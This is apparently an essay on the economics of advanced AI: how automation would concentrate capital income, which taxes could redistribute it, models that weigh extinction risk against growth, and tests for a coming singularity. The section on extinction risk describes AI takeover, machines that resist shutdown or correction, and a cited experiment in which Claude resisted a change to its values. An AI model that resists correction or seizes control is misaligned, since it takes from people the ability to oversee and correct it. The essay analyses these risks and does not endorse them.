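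Share ownership is already very unequal. Among American households, the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, the next 40 percent own 6 percent, and the poorer half own 1 percent. Suppose all income went to shareholders in these proportions and output per person started at 90,000 dollars. After a tenfold rise in output, the average person in the poorer half would receive 18,000 dollars a year. After a hundredfold rise, that person would receive 180,000 dollars, and the average person in the richest 1 percent would receive about 490 million dollars.

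Other property would not make up much of the difference. Houses account for about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house does not help produce chips, robots or energy. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth at all. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021) argue in *Uneven Growth* that automation already increases inequality by raising capital incomes as well as the pay of skilled workers.

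Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen further after full automation. Large investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to the public, and the share of US corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. If a rich family's wealth grew by 20 percent a year and a poorer family's by 15, the ratio between them would increase more than eightfold in 50 years. People could no longer catch up by working or founding a company, so a family that spent its capital could probably never earn it back, and inheritance would matter much more.

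In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that the economy would ever reach this point. He argues that capital can outgrow labour forever only if the return on new machines always covers their depreciation and compensates savers for waiting. AI hardware may lose 30 percent of its value each year as better models appear. If savers also want 3 percent, a machine must produce a third of its own value every year, no matter how many others exist. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70 or 80 percent of income.

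This objection is a good reason to doubt that the labour share will reach zero, but it is also an argument against unlimited growth driven by machines. Explosive growth at ordinary saving rates requires machines that produce more than their own value each year, which is well above Albrecht's threshold. Anyone who expects a benign singularity has already assumed that machines exceed that threshold, and so cannot use the objection to argue that incomes will stay equal.

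Albrecht also says that perfect substitution would make labour worthless. The standard model does not imply this, because a worker in it still earns B however many machines there are.

### What each remedy needs

The proposed remedies depend on different conditions, and a remedy that suits the transition may fail after full automation.

| Remedy | What it needs in order to work | Across countries |
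|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax that pays for equal transfers | People must still consume much of the output | One country can act alone, if it has rich consumers |
| Tax on capital or its income | Owners must keep saving despite the tax | Countries must coordinate, or capital leaves |
| Tax on land and natural resources | Officials must separate the value of land from that of buildings | One country can act alone, because land cannot leave |
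| Public fund that owns shares | The fund must buy early and reinvest part of its returns | It can hold foreign shares, if the country can afford them |
| Subsidised private shares for everyone | Small savers must keep their shares and earn good returns | The same limit applies |
| Windfall clause, a company's promise to share exceptional profits | The company must make such profits and keep its word | The company chooses who benefits |

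Governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, so their revenue would shrink just as more people needed help. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, propose moving to consumption taxes as the labour share falls. Everyone who spends would pay a consumption tax, including people who live on capital. A constant rate would not penalise saving, because it takes the same fraction whether a person spends now or later. Governments could also tax AI services this way, but only when consumers buy them. Taxing the chips and robots that firms use in production would discourage investment.

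Consumption taxes would fail if AI systems used most of the output for their own purposes and left little for people to consume. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the machines' capital directly. They compare setting the rate to deciding how much of a forest to cut, since taking too much now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4 percent.

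In Korinek and Suh's model, a fully automated economy grows by 18 percent a year. A 25 percent tax on the machines' net income would lower its growth to 13 percent, and a 50 percent tax to 8 percent. The higher tax would raise twice as much money at first, but after 14 years the lower one would raise more.

Trammell and Patel still favour a progressive tax on capital, mainly because they want power as well as income to stay widely spread. Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying it. If savers insist on 5 percent after tax and the government takes half of the return, firms have to find investments that earn 10 percent, so they buy less equipment and wages fall. Coordination between countries does not solve this, since savers everywhere can save less.

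The objection that a capital tax reduces wages is strong during the transition, while workers depend on equipment. It is much weaker under full automation, when machines are perfect substitutes for workers, because the wage no longer depends on how many machines there are. A capital tax would then slow growth without reducing wages. Trammell and Patel later added that a flat consumption tax with equal payments would avoid slowing growth, but would not stop capital ownership from becoming concentrated.

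Land taxes discourage neither saving nor investment. They can't raise more than the income from land and natural resources, which is about 5 percent of total income. Trammell and Patel therefore think these taxes could not contain inequality. The revenue could still support a good standard of living if output grew enough. Five percent of output, divided equally, would give each person $4,500 a year today, $45,000 if output per person rose tenfold, and $450,000 if it rose a hundredfold.

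How a universal payment is funded matters as much as its size. In *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, Benzell and Ye (2024) model 17 regions in a scenario where the US capital share rises to 60 percent by 2060. A universal payment of 5,000 dollars a year, funded by an income or consumption tax, makes the lowest-earning 76 percent of Americans clearly better off and lowers US GDP in 2050 by only 2 to 3 percent. If the United States alone raised its corporate tax to fund the payment, companies would leave and every group would be worse off. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) also favour a tax-funded basic income in cases where nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

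Spreading ownership is difficult. Benzell and Ye test a programme that gives low- and middle-earning Americans under 35 a 500-dollar annual subsidy for saving and discourages them from spending the savings early. It helps low-skilled people born between 1980 and 2009, but the taxes that fund it leave GDP about 5 percent lower by 2100. Any such scheme also has to stop poor households from selling their shares when they need cash, because under full automation they could hardly buy the shares back with their wages.

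A public fund avoids that problem. If it owned a tenth of all capital, output rose tenfold and nearly all income went to capital, it could pay everyone about as much as today's average output per person. But a fund that paid out everything would stop growing, and its share of the economy would shrink as private owners reinvested. The fund would also need to be able to invest in the private companies where much of the growth happens. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out its returns.

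A windfall clause depends on AI companies becoming extraordinarily profitable. Trammell and Patel note that the inventors of a new technology usually keep little of the gain. Most of the profit from railways went to people who shipped goods on them, and a promise by the railway companies to share their own profits would not have covered it. If the largest profits from AI went to the owners of energy, land or robot factories, a clause signed by AI laboratories would not cover them.

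### Payments and taxes across borders

Payments within one country would not help people elsewhere, and poor countries could lose their main way of getting richer. For decades they have grown by combining cheap labour with imported equipment and methods. Under full automation, labour would no longer attract investment, and Trammell and Patel expect national incomes to stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country starts with. Natural resources would help some countries, but these resources earn little of the world's income, and foreigners often own them, including about half of South Africa's.

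Benzell and Ye find a similar pattern with only partial automation. By 2050, faster automation raises US GDP by more than 70 percent and leaves world GDP almost unchanged. Capital flows to the countries where labour is expensive and machines become profitable soonest, which raises interest rates and slows growth elsewhere. China does not adopt the newest technology until 2046.

Faster growth would also make capital harder to tax. Trammell and Patel consider two countries with equal capital, one of which raises its tax, so investors send all new investment to the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much capital after about a decade at a return of 5 percent a year, or after one year at 100 percent. A tax haven could then outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Consumption taxes would be harder to avoid, because people move abroad less readily than money does, but a country whose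 citizens own few machines would have little consumption to tax.

Redistribution also needs governments that answer to people without capital. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work by letting people keep most of what they earn. They concede that ordinary people would lose the influence they have as workers, but suggest that people might keep some power through their ability to cause harm. A reader replied under the essay that this ability would instead give governments a reason to control their populations more tightly. The reader also expected AI systems to know more about new kinds of capital than any human investor, and so to end up owning most of it. People would then receive part of the output only if they could still control the machines.

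## The risk of extinction in economic models

If people lost control of the machines, they could lose their lives as well as their share of the output. Economists have asked how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in exchange for very fast growth, and how much it should pay to reduce that chance.

### Capable machines with the wrong goals

In the Dallas Fed's extinction scenario, the machines "become malevolent", but the argument that worries safety researchers doesn't depend on this. Growiec and Prettner (2025) explain in *The Economics of p(doom)* that AI could take over without being hostile or conscious if it were powerful enough and its goals conflicted with people's, for example over energy.

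A highly intelligent machine could pursue almost any goal, including a bad one. Whatever its goal, it is more likely to succeed if it stays switched on and controls more resources. If people told it to maximise a measure of consumption that left out fresh water, it would have no reason to supply any. A machine with good goals might also resist correction if people later discovered a harmful side effect. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude resisted a change to its values.

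Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile addresses the risk of extinction. A docile machine would have to know how people could control it, tell them honestly, and have no goal that their control would prevent it from reaching. The intelligence explosion makes this condition harder to meet, because every later machine must be docile too. If each generation had a 99 percent chance of staying docile, the chance that 50 generations in a row did so would be only about 60 percent.

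Competition could also lead people to give up control voluntarily. Growiec and Prettner expect firms and armies that keep slow human decision-makers to lose to those that do not. Full automation includes management and government, so they conclude that a singularity requires an AI takeover. That conclusion goes too far if people can delegate decisions and still take them back, as shareholders can with managers. But the argument about competition explains why the benign and extinction versions could begin the same way.

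Extinction may require less automation than abundance does. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its dangers, because damage to a single link can do great harm. Someone with an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### One more year of dangerous growth

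In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) first considers a simple case in which society decides how many years to use advanced AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent but also brings a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and chose them to illustrate the trade-off.

The average American consumes about 40,000 dollars a year, so a 10 percent rise from another year of AI is worth about 4,000 dollars. Official values of a statistical life imply that a year of life is worth about 250,000 dollars. A 1 percent chance of losing it costs about 2,500 dollars, so another year of AI is worth the risk. At a 2 percent risk, the cost is 5,000 dollars and society should stop at once. The gain and the loss both apply to every future year, so the length of the future does not affect this comparison.

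As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. Let v be that number, g the growth that AI brings and p the yearly risk of extinction. Society should stop when

v = g/p

With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent, it should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls.

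Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. If γ is 2, the value falls to a quarter, and if γ is 3, to an eighth. The table shows what Jones's rule recommends at a yearly risk of 1 percent.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
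| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

If γ is 1, society should accept a one in three chance of extinction in exchange for a 55-fold rise in living standards. If γ is 2, it should stop within five years. Growiec and Prettner report that most estimates of γ from people's behaviour are above 1. Those estimates come from ordinary choices about work, saving and risk, and nobody has observed how people value a 55-fold rise in income.

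### The value of infinite consumption

When γ is 2, the well-being that a person gets from consumption c follows the formula

u = −1/c

If today's consumption is set to 1, utility u is −2 at half that level, −1 at today's level, and 0 when consumption is infinite. Going from today's consumption to infinite consumption therefore adds as much utility as going from half of today's to today's. Someone who consumes 40,000 dollars a year would gain no more from unlimited wealth than someone who consumes 20,000 would gain from doubling their consumption.

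Jones also sets the value of being dead at zero on this scale and adds a constant of 7 to the formula, which makes a year of life today worth six years of consumption. Life is then worth 6 units a year at today's consumption and 7 at infinite consumption. If people must choose between today's consumption forever and a gamble that brings either immediate infinite consumption or extinction, they should accept a risk of extinction of at most one in seven, or about 14 percent, because a six in seven chance of 7 units is worth 6.

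Without AI, however, consumption would still grow. At 2 percent a year it doubles in 35 years, which raises well-being from 6 to 6.5. Jones discounts the future by 2 percent a year, half of it to account for ordinary mortality. With that discount rate, ordinary growth provides half the gain in well-being that an immediate singularity would, and the acceptable risk of extinction falls from 14 to 7 percent.

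The same calculation gives the largest one-time risk that society should accept in other cases. Without AI, people live 100 years on average. In the columns with longer lives, AI halves the mortality rate, so people live 200 years on average.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Immediate singularity | Immediate singularity and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
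| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, well-being has no upper limit, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing. If γ is 2 or 3, infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10 percent growth does.

The limit of 7 units may be too low. The formula measures how the value of extra money falls, but a singularity would also bring new goods to buy. Trammell and Jones think new goods explain why American well-being has grown more since 1940 than the conventional formula implies. If they could double well-being from 6 to 12 units, a 50 percent risk would break even in the simple gamble. Nobody can estimate the value of goods that do not exist yet, so the low figures in the table are less certain than they appear.

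### Longer lives

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than any amount of money does. Extra years of life and extinction risk are measured in the same units, so the gain from longer lives does not shrink as the value of additional consumption falls. If AI only halved mortality and growth stayed at 2 percent, the acceptable risk under Jones's formula with γ at 2 would still be about 26 percent.

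This result assumes that people cannot get longer lives in any other way. If ordinary medicine would achieve part of the gain, or a less dangerous AI could, only the rest counts as a benefit of the risky system. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if people became confident that a treatment for ageing would arrive within a few years, it might make sense to postpone superintelligence by decades while safety research continued, since most of them would still live to see superintelligence.

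Extra years of life may also be worth less the more of them a person already has. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Jones's model applies diminishing returns to consumption but not to additional years, which makes it more favourable to risky AI.

### A much stricter threshold

Growiec and Prettner find that society should accept a one-time risk of no more than 0.28 percent (one passage misprints this as 0.0028 percent). They assume that γ is 1.5, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, and people discount the future by 3 percent a year. They also find that society should accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. The two results are consistent because, at that discount rate, a loss 196 years away counts for 0.28 percent of an immediate one.

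Their threshold is far below Jones's, although they assume faster growth and a lower γ than he does in his middle case. The difference comes mostly from the higher value they give to life today. They set well-being to zero at a minimum subsistence level, and their results fit a present consumption of about 47,000 times that level. They seem to have measured consumption in dollars a year and set the minimum at one dollar. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. In their model, people are already so close to maximum well-being that growth can add almost nothing. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption and everything else stayed the same, the acceptable risk would be about 16 percent.

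Growiec and Prettner's estimates of what people should pay for safety are less sensitive to this assumption. With γ at 1, people in a fully automated economy should give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure would still be 80 percent. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because an economy growing at 30 percent a year makes up the 87.5 percent loss in about seven years.

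### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will develop AI despite the risk. He compares the risk to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of those infected and led Americans to give up nearly 4 percent of a year's GDP, mostly by limiting their own activity. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, more than a year's output per person.

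How much society should spend on safety depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, there is a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and safety work can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best spending level is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

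| Change from the main case | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life is worth 5 million dollars | 8.3% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

If the risk is low enough, the best amount to spend on safety is nothing, because even the first dollar would bring more benefit as consumption. In the main case, this threshold is an initial risk of about 0.24 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk, the effectiveness of safety work and the value of life at random from wide ranges. The best spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of simulations and zero in 33 percent.

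In slides from February 2026, Jones makes a much smaller practical suggestion. He says it is easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of US GDP on safety, about 100 billion dollars a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about 50 million dollars in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, though spending has probably risen a lot since then.

The effectiveness of safety work is the weakest input to Jones's calculation, because nobody has measured how much a dollar of it reduces the risk of extinction. A hundred billion dollars could also be hard to spend well at first if there are few qualified researchers. But the calculation gives no weight to people not yet born, so it doesn't depend on contested views about the distant future.

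### Future generations and people alive now

Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Jones shows that if lives do not get longer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people come closer to valuing the distant future equally with the present, even if the reward is a singularity. If AI lengthens lives, the result reverses, because every later generation would benefit too. With γ at 2 and very little discounting, the acceptable risk rises from 3 percent to 91 percent.

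Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. He notes that many people consider the risk of extinction much worse. The survivors could rebuild after a disaster that killed a tenth of the population. Adding this concern to the model would lower the acceptable risk.

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out and counts only people alive today. They have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence succeeded, he assumes, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the risk of immediate death for everyone, launching it now instead of never gives people longer expected lives if

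(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Waiting can make AI safer, so Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97 percent risk of extinction. In most of his models the best delay is between a few months and several years. He favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly, because researchers can learn most about safety from the finished system. The longest waits come when safety improves slowly but steadily. If it improves quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little.

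Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" under present circumstances. He was shocked that Bostrom made it, because Bostrom had long been a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Average life expectancy is also a poor description of a gamble. Just below the 97 percent threshold, everyone would almost certainly die at once, and the average would rise only because of a small chance of extremely long lives.

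Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that concern for all future people would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation to reduce the risk of extinction, but that democratic governments cannot demand such sacrifices. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to reduce the risk, as Jones's calculations for people alive today also suggest.

### Who takes the risk and who gains

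These models have a single planner decide for everyone, but people would want different things. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone with half the average American's income, and 13 to someone with twice the average. If AI brought 10 percent growth and a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction, the poorer person should want to continue and the richer one to stop. Bostrom adds that old and sick people have more reason to want an early launch than young and healthy ones.

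Poorer people would have reason to accept the risk only if growth raised their own consumption. Jones's models assume that everyone consumes the average amount. If most of the income went to the owners of machines, people who own little would face the same risk of death as the owners but gain much less. Unequal ownership would therefore lower the risk that most people should accept.

In practice, the decision may fall to a few company executives and political leaders, who Growiec and Prettner think are unusually willing to take existential risks, and competitors may push them to continue. Jones notes that AI laboratories do not bear the full risk they impose on others, and suggests a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. O'Neill and colleagues blame the wider economic system, in which competition and the pursuit of growth reward speed over safety. In their view, the probability of extinction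 depends partly on economic policy, whereas Jones treats the initial risk as given.

### Estimates of the probability

Growiec and Prettner divide the probability of an AI catastrophe into four parts. Let p1 be the chance that AI able to do all work better than people arrives, p2 the chance that it then takes over, p3 the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and p4 the chance that good goals go wrong later and people cannot correct them. Then

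p(doom) = p1 · p2 · p3 + p1 · p2 · (1 − p3) · p4

If each probability is one-half, the total is 19 percent. Someone who thinks that such AI is certain to arrive but only 30 percent likely to take over could reach almost the same total. Jones's threshold applies to a society that has decided to use the technology, so it should be compared with the risk without p1. In the first example, that risk is 37.5 percent, twice the total.

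No experts have published estimates of all four parts, but many have estimated the total. Growiec and Prettner's April 2026 version takes the following figures from the website of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI.

| Person or group | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety writer | above 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety | above 80% |
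| Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster and former OpenAI researcher | 70% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 50% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk, entrepreneur | 10–20% |
| "Superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records | 0.38% |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | below 0.01% |

These numbers are not strictly comparable, because people have different periods in mind and some include a permanent loss of human control as well as extinction. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast in March 2026 was a 5 percent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points. That may be too low, since forecasters cannot collect points for correctly predicting human extinction.

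Surveys of researchers also show wide disagreement. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and the average was above 10 percent. According to O'Neill and colleagues, 38 percent of computer scientists in a 2023 survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Growiec and Prettner cite a study that found two camps among experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The camps disagreed partly because some experts were less familiar than others with the main ideas of AI safety.

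With γ at 2, the highest acceptable risk of extinction in Jones's model is about 5 percent if AI only speeds up growth and 29 percent if it also lengthens lives. LeCun's estimate of the risk would justify going ahead in both cases, and Hinton's in neither. The median researcher's estimate is at or above 5 percent but well below 29 percent. A planner who maximises expected well-being would use the average of the estimates, which is 25 percent for Hinton's and LeCun's. Weighting the two equally is hard to defend, but even a one-in-five weight on Hinton's would give an average of about 10 percent.

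More evidence could narrow the range of estimates before anyone has to decide. Bostrom models a policy of testing an AI repeatedly as it becomes safer and launching it only when the results are good enough. In his model, tests help people avoid launching the most dangerous systems and launch safer ones sooner. But he assumes people could rarely tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, even with the tests.

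## Testing whether a singularity is near

The tests in Bostrom's model would examine a finished AI system. Economists have looked for earlier warnings in the national accounts, interest rates, and estimates of world population and output over thousands of years.

### Nordhaus's six tests

In Nordhaus's growth model, information capital gradually takes over production, which should change several ordinary statistics long before growth reaches 20 percent a year. Nordhaus checked six of these statistics against US data that end in about 2015. He published the final version of the paper in 2021, but the data he archived with it include files from 2014 and 2016.

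| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | Result to about 2015 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between labour and capital | Elasticity above one | Ambiguous | Some newer models explode even with an elasticity below one |
| Productivity | Growth speeds up | Negative | Labour productivity has grown 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 |
| Capital share | Rises towards 100 percent | Positive, but 80 percent only around 2100 | About 47 percent in late 2026, slightly ahead of the trend |
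| Capital-output ratio | Rises ever faster | Negative | A dollar of new capital still produces no more than it used to |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100 percent | Positive, but more than a century away | An investment boom, from a small base |
| Mismeasurement | Unexplained gains in industries that use computers | Negative | Larger gains in sectors exposed to AI |

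The first test matters most in Nordhaus's model but has the least clear evidence. When capital's share of income rises along with capital per worker, machines may be good substitutes for labour, or technical change may have favoured capital. Nordhaus estimates an elasticity of 1.08 for 1948 to 2014 if technical change was neutral, and 0.66 if it had a steady bias. Earlier estimates, from 0.7 to 1.25, also fall on both sides of one. For information-processing equipment alone, he calculates 1.57 since 1929 but only 0.71 since 2000, when computers kept getting cheaper and their share of the capital stock fell.

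An elasticity of substitution between labour and capital below one would not rule out a singularity. In the data-driven model by Farboodi and colleagues, growth becomes infinite even if labour and capital are complements at every moment. An elasticity measured while people still do essential tasks also gives little information about an economy in which machines can do those tasks.

Nordhaus found no acceleration in productivity. Growth in total factor productivity rose from the late nineteenth century to a peak in the 1950s and has been slow since about 1970. More recently, output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, and the rise over the whole year was 2.1 percent. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises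 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts average annual growth since the end of 2019 at 2.2 percent, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. The earlier period includes the financial crisis and its slow aftermath, so part of the improvement is a return to normal. These figures also measure labour productivity, which rises when firms buy more equipment even if technology does not improve.

Nordhaus's best-known projection extrapolates the capital share, which had risen by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that pace, it would reach 80 percent, where his simulation crosses the growth threshold, around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend implies a share of about 40 percent in 2015 and 45 percent in 2026. The Tribune reports that workers received 53.0 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47 percent is about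 two points above the trend. If the capital share rose from 47 percent at the same pace, it would reach 80 percent in about 2096.

Nordhaus considered his figures an upper bound, partly because income other than pay includes depreciation. Computers and software wear out or go out of date quickly, so as firms use more of them, a larger part of income goes to replacing them. This raises the measured capital share without making owners richer.

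The fourth test compares the stock of capital with output. Near a singularity, capital adjusted for quality should grow faster and faster relative to output. In the United States, the ratio of capital to output had been falling slowly since 1960. In a related test, Nachtrieb (2026), in *Equations of Motion for an Economy*, examines whether a dollar spent on new capital produces more than it once did, and finds no increase in 75 years of data. According to Nachtrieb, electrification, computers and the internet made capital cheaper but not more productive per dollar. If AI raised the productivity of new capital by 1 percent a year, growth would nearly double within about 13 years, the average life of capital. The effect should therefore appear in the national accounts, but perhaps only a decade after firms adopt AI on a large scale.

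Information capital made up a growing share of all capital, mainly because of software and research. Nordhaus extrapolated the trend and found that the share would not reach 80 percent within a century. Investment has since boomed. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up only 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth, before subtracting imports of these goods. Even so, the stock grows slowly because the equipment and software wear out quickly. If a quarter of the stock wears out each year and the economy grows by 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, investing 4 percent of GDP supports a stock worth about 13 percent of GDP, or about 4 percent of all capital. Tripling the investment would raise the stock to about an eighth of all capital. Nordhaus's category also includes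 research and entertainment, but a test that requires an 80 percent share could stay negative through a very large AI boom.

The last test is whether statisticians are missing the gains, as Hal Varian, then chief economist at Google, had argued. Nordhaus pointed out that businesses buy most information technology, about 77 percent of it in 2002. If the statistics understated how much the technology had improved, airlines and shops that use it would show unexplained productivity gains. He found no broad gains of this kind between 1987 and 2014. Only the computer and electronics industry stood out, at 8 percent a year. The productivity gains that the Dallas Fed has found in sectors exposed to AI are the first hint of the pattern he was looking for, although so far the evidence is only a correlation.

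Consumers buy the rest, worth about 2.5 percent of GDP. Nordhaus calculated that if official figures understated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, they would understate it for the whole economy by 0.025 points. The correct figure is 0.25 points, which is 2.5 percent of 10. An understatement of that size is noticeable when total factor productivity grows by 1 percent a year, but it is too small to hide an explosion in growth.

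### What slow trends can miss

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near". He was right that these statistics showed no sign of one up to 2015. How far into the future his conclusion holds depends on his assumption that machines replace labour gradually. In an online comment, *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson called Nordhaus's model "far from the only possible economic model" of a singularity, but praised it as a standard for later work.

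Nordhaus's tests could miss an approaching jump in growth. In Hanson's model, growth stays ordinary until robots become cheaper than workers, and then it jumps. In the earlier example of a robot that gets 10 percent cheaper every year, this takes 27 years. A statistician who applied Nordhaus's tests in year 26 would find a steady capital share and ordinary productivity growth. The price of robots would give a much better warning than anything in the national accounts.

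Measures of what AI can do are an alternative to economic statistics. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply within about a year, while the capital share moved by perhaps half a point. But capability measures have misled forecasters before. Anyone who had watched only the price of computing since 1940 would have expected an explosion in economic growth several times. National accounts react late, while technical benchmarks can give false alarms because they can improve for decades without much effect on output.

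Some people who expect faster change still take Nordhaus's tests seriously. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of his article, one participant accepted them as evidence against an early singularity. Based on economic arguments of this kind, the participant put the chance of one before 2100 at probably less than half, but added that a singularity a hundred years away would still be one of the most important facts about the future.

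### Population and output since antiquity

Nordhaus used less than a century of data for most of his tests. Over thousands of years, growth has accelerated greatly, and several researchers have fitted that history with curves that reach infinity at a finite date.

The most famous curve reached its date three weeks ago. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, predicted that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two millennia. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, explains that they fitted the equation

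dN/dt = a · N^(1+k)

to 24 estimates of world population N between the years 0 and 1958. The best value of k was about 1. The growth rate is then proportional to the population itself, which is the same feedback as in a Type II explosion, and the population follows a hyperbola that doubles each time the remaining time halves. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that the calculation assumed no nuclear war and unlimited food.

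The curve predicted world population well for decades. In 1987 Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms notes that the population was ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway between the prediction and the date it predicted. A chart in *End of the world in 2026?* shows that newer data fall below the curve from around 2000. By November 2025 the fitted curve gave about 179 billion people, while the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

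The growth rate had departed from the curve much earlier. On a simple hyperbola, the growth rate equals one divided by the number of years left until the singularity, so the curve required about 1.5 percent a year in 1960 and 3 percent in 1994. Actual growth peaked at about 2 percent in the 1960s and was back to 1.5 percent by 1994. The level was still on schedule because growth had exceeded the required rate before it began to fall from its 1960s peak. Growth rates are therefore a better test for a singularity than levels, because they turn decades earlier.

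*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the omission of resource limits. Such limits probably had little to do with it, since food per person increased over these decades. Birth rates fell because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer, better educated and able to use contraception.

In a 1993 article, *Population Growth and Technological Change*, which covers one million BC to 1990, Michael Kremer explained why a hyperbola had fitted for so long. He assumed that more people have more ideas, which everyone can then use, and that for most of history better technology allowed more people to survive instead of making each person richer. A larger population therefore produced faster technical progress, which produced faster population growth.

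Kremer tested this on regions that lost contact with each other when the sea rose at the end of the last ice age. If the theory is right, larger regions should have progressed faster because they started with more people. By 1500, the regions' order by technology and population density matched their order by size, with the combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the Australian mainland, had died out. Five regions make a small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as size, but the results could have contradicted the theory.

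The feedback between output and population broke when richer societies stopped having more children. Advanced AI could restore it, because an economy can turn extra output into chips that run more AI researchers. The hyperbolic curve fitted to ancient data is therefore more relevant to a world in which machines do the research than to the one in which growth slowed, but the fit cannot show whether such a world is close.

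Robin Hanson interpreted the same history as a series of jumps between steady growth rates. In a 2000 paper, he fitted world output with separate periods of exponential growth. Output doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every 1,000 years after they took up farming, and about every 15 years once industry spread. Growth thus became about 250 times faster at the first change and about 65 times faster at the second. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson took this as a weak hint that a new period of growth might begin within about a century. The forecast rests on only two earlier jumps, and the model gives no warning of the next one, because growth is steady within each period.

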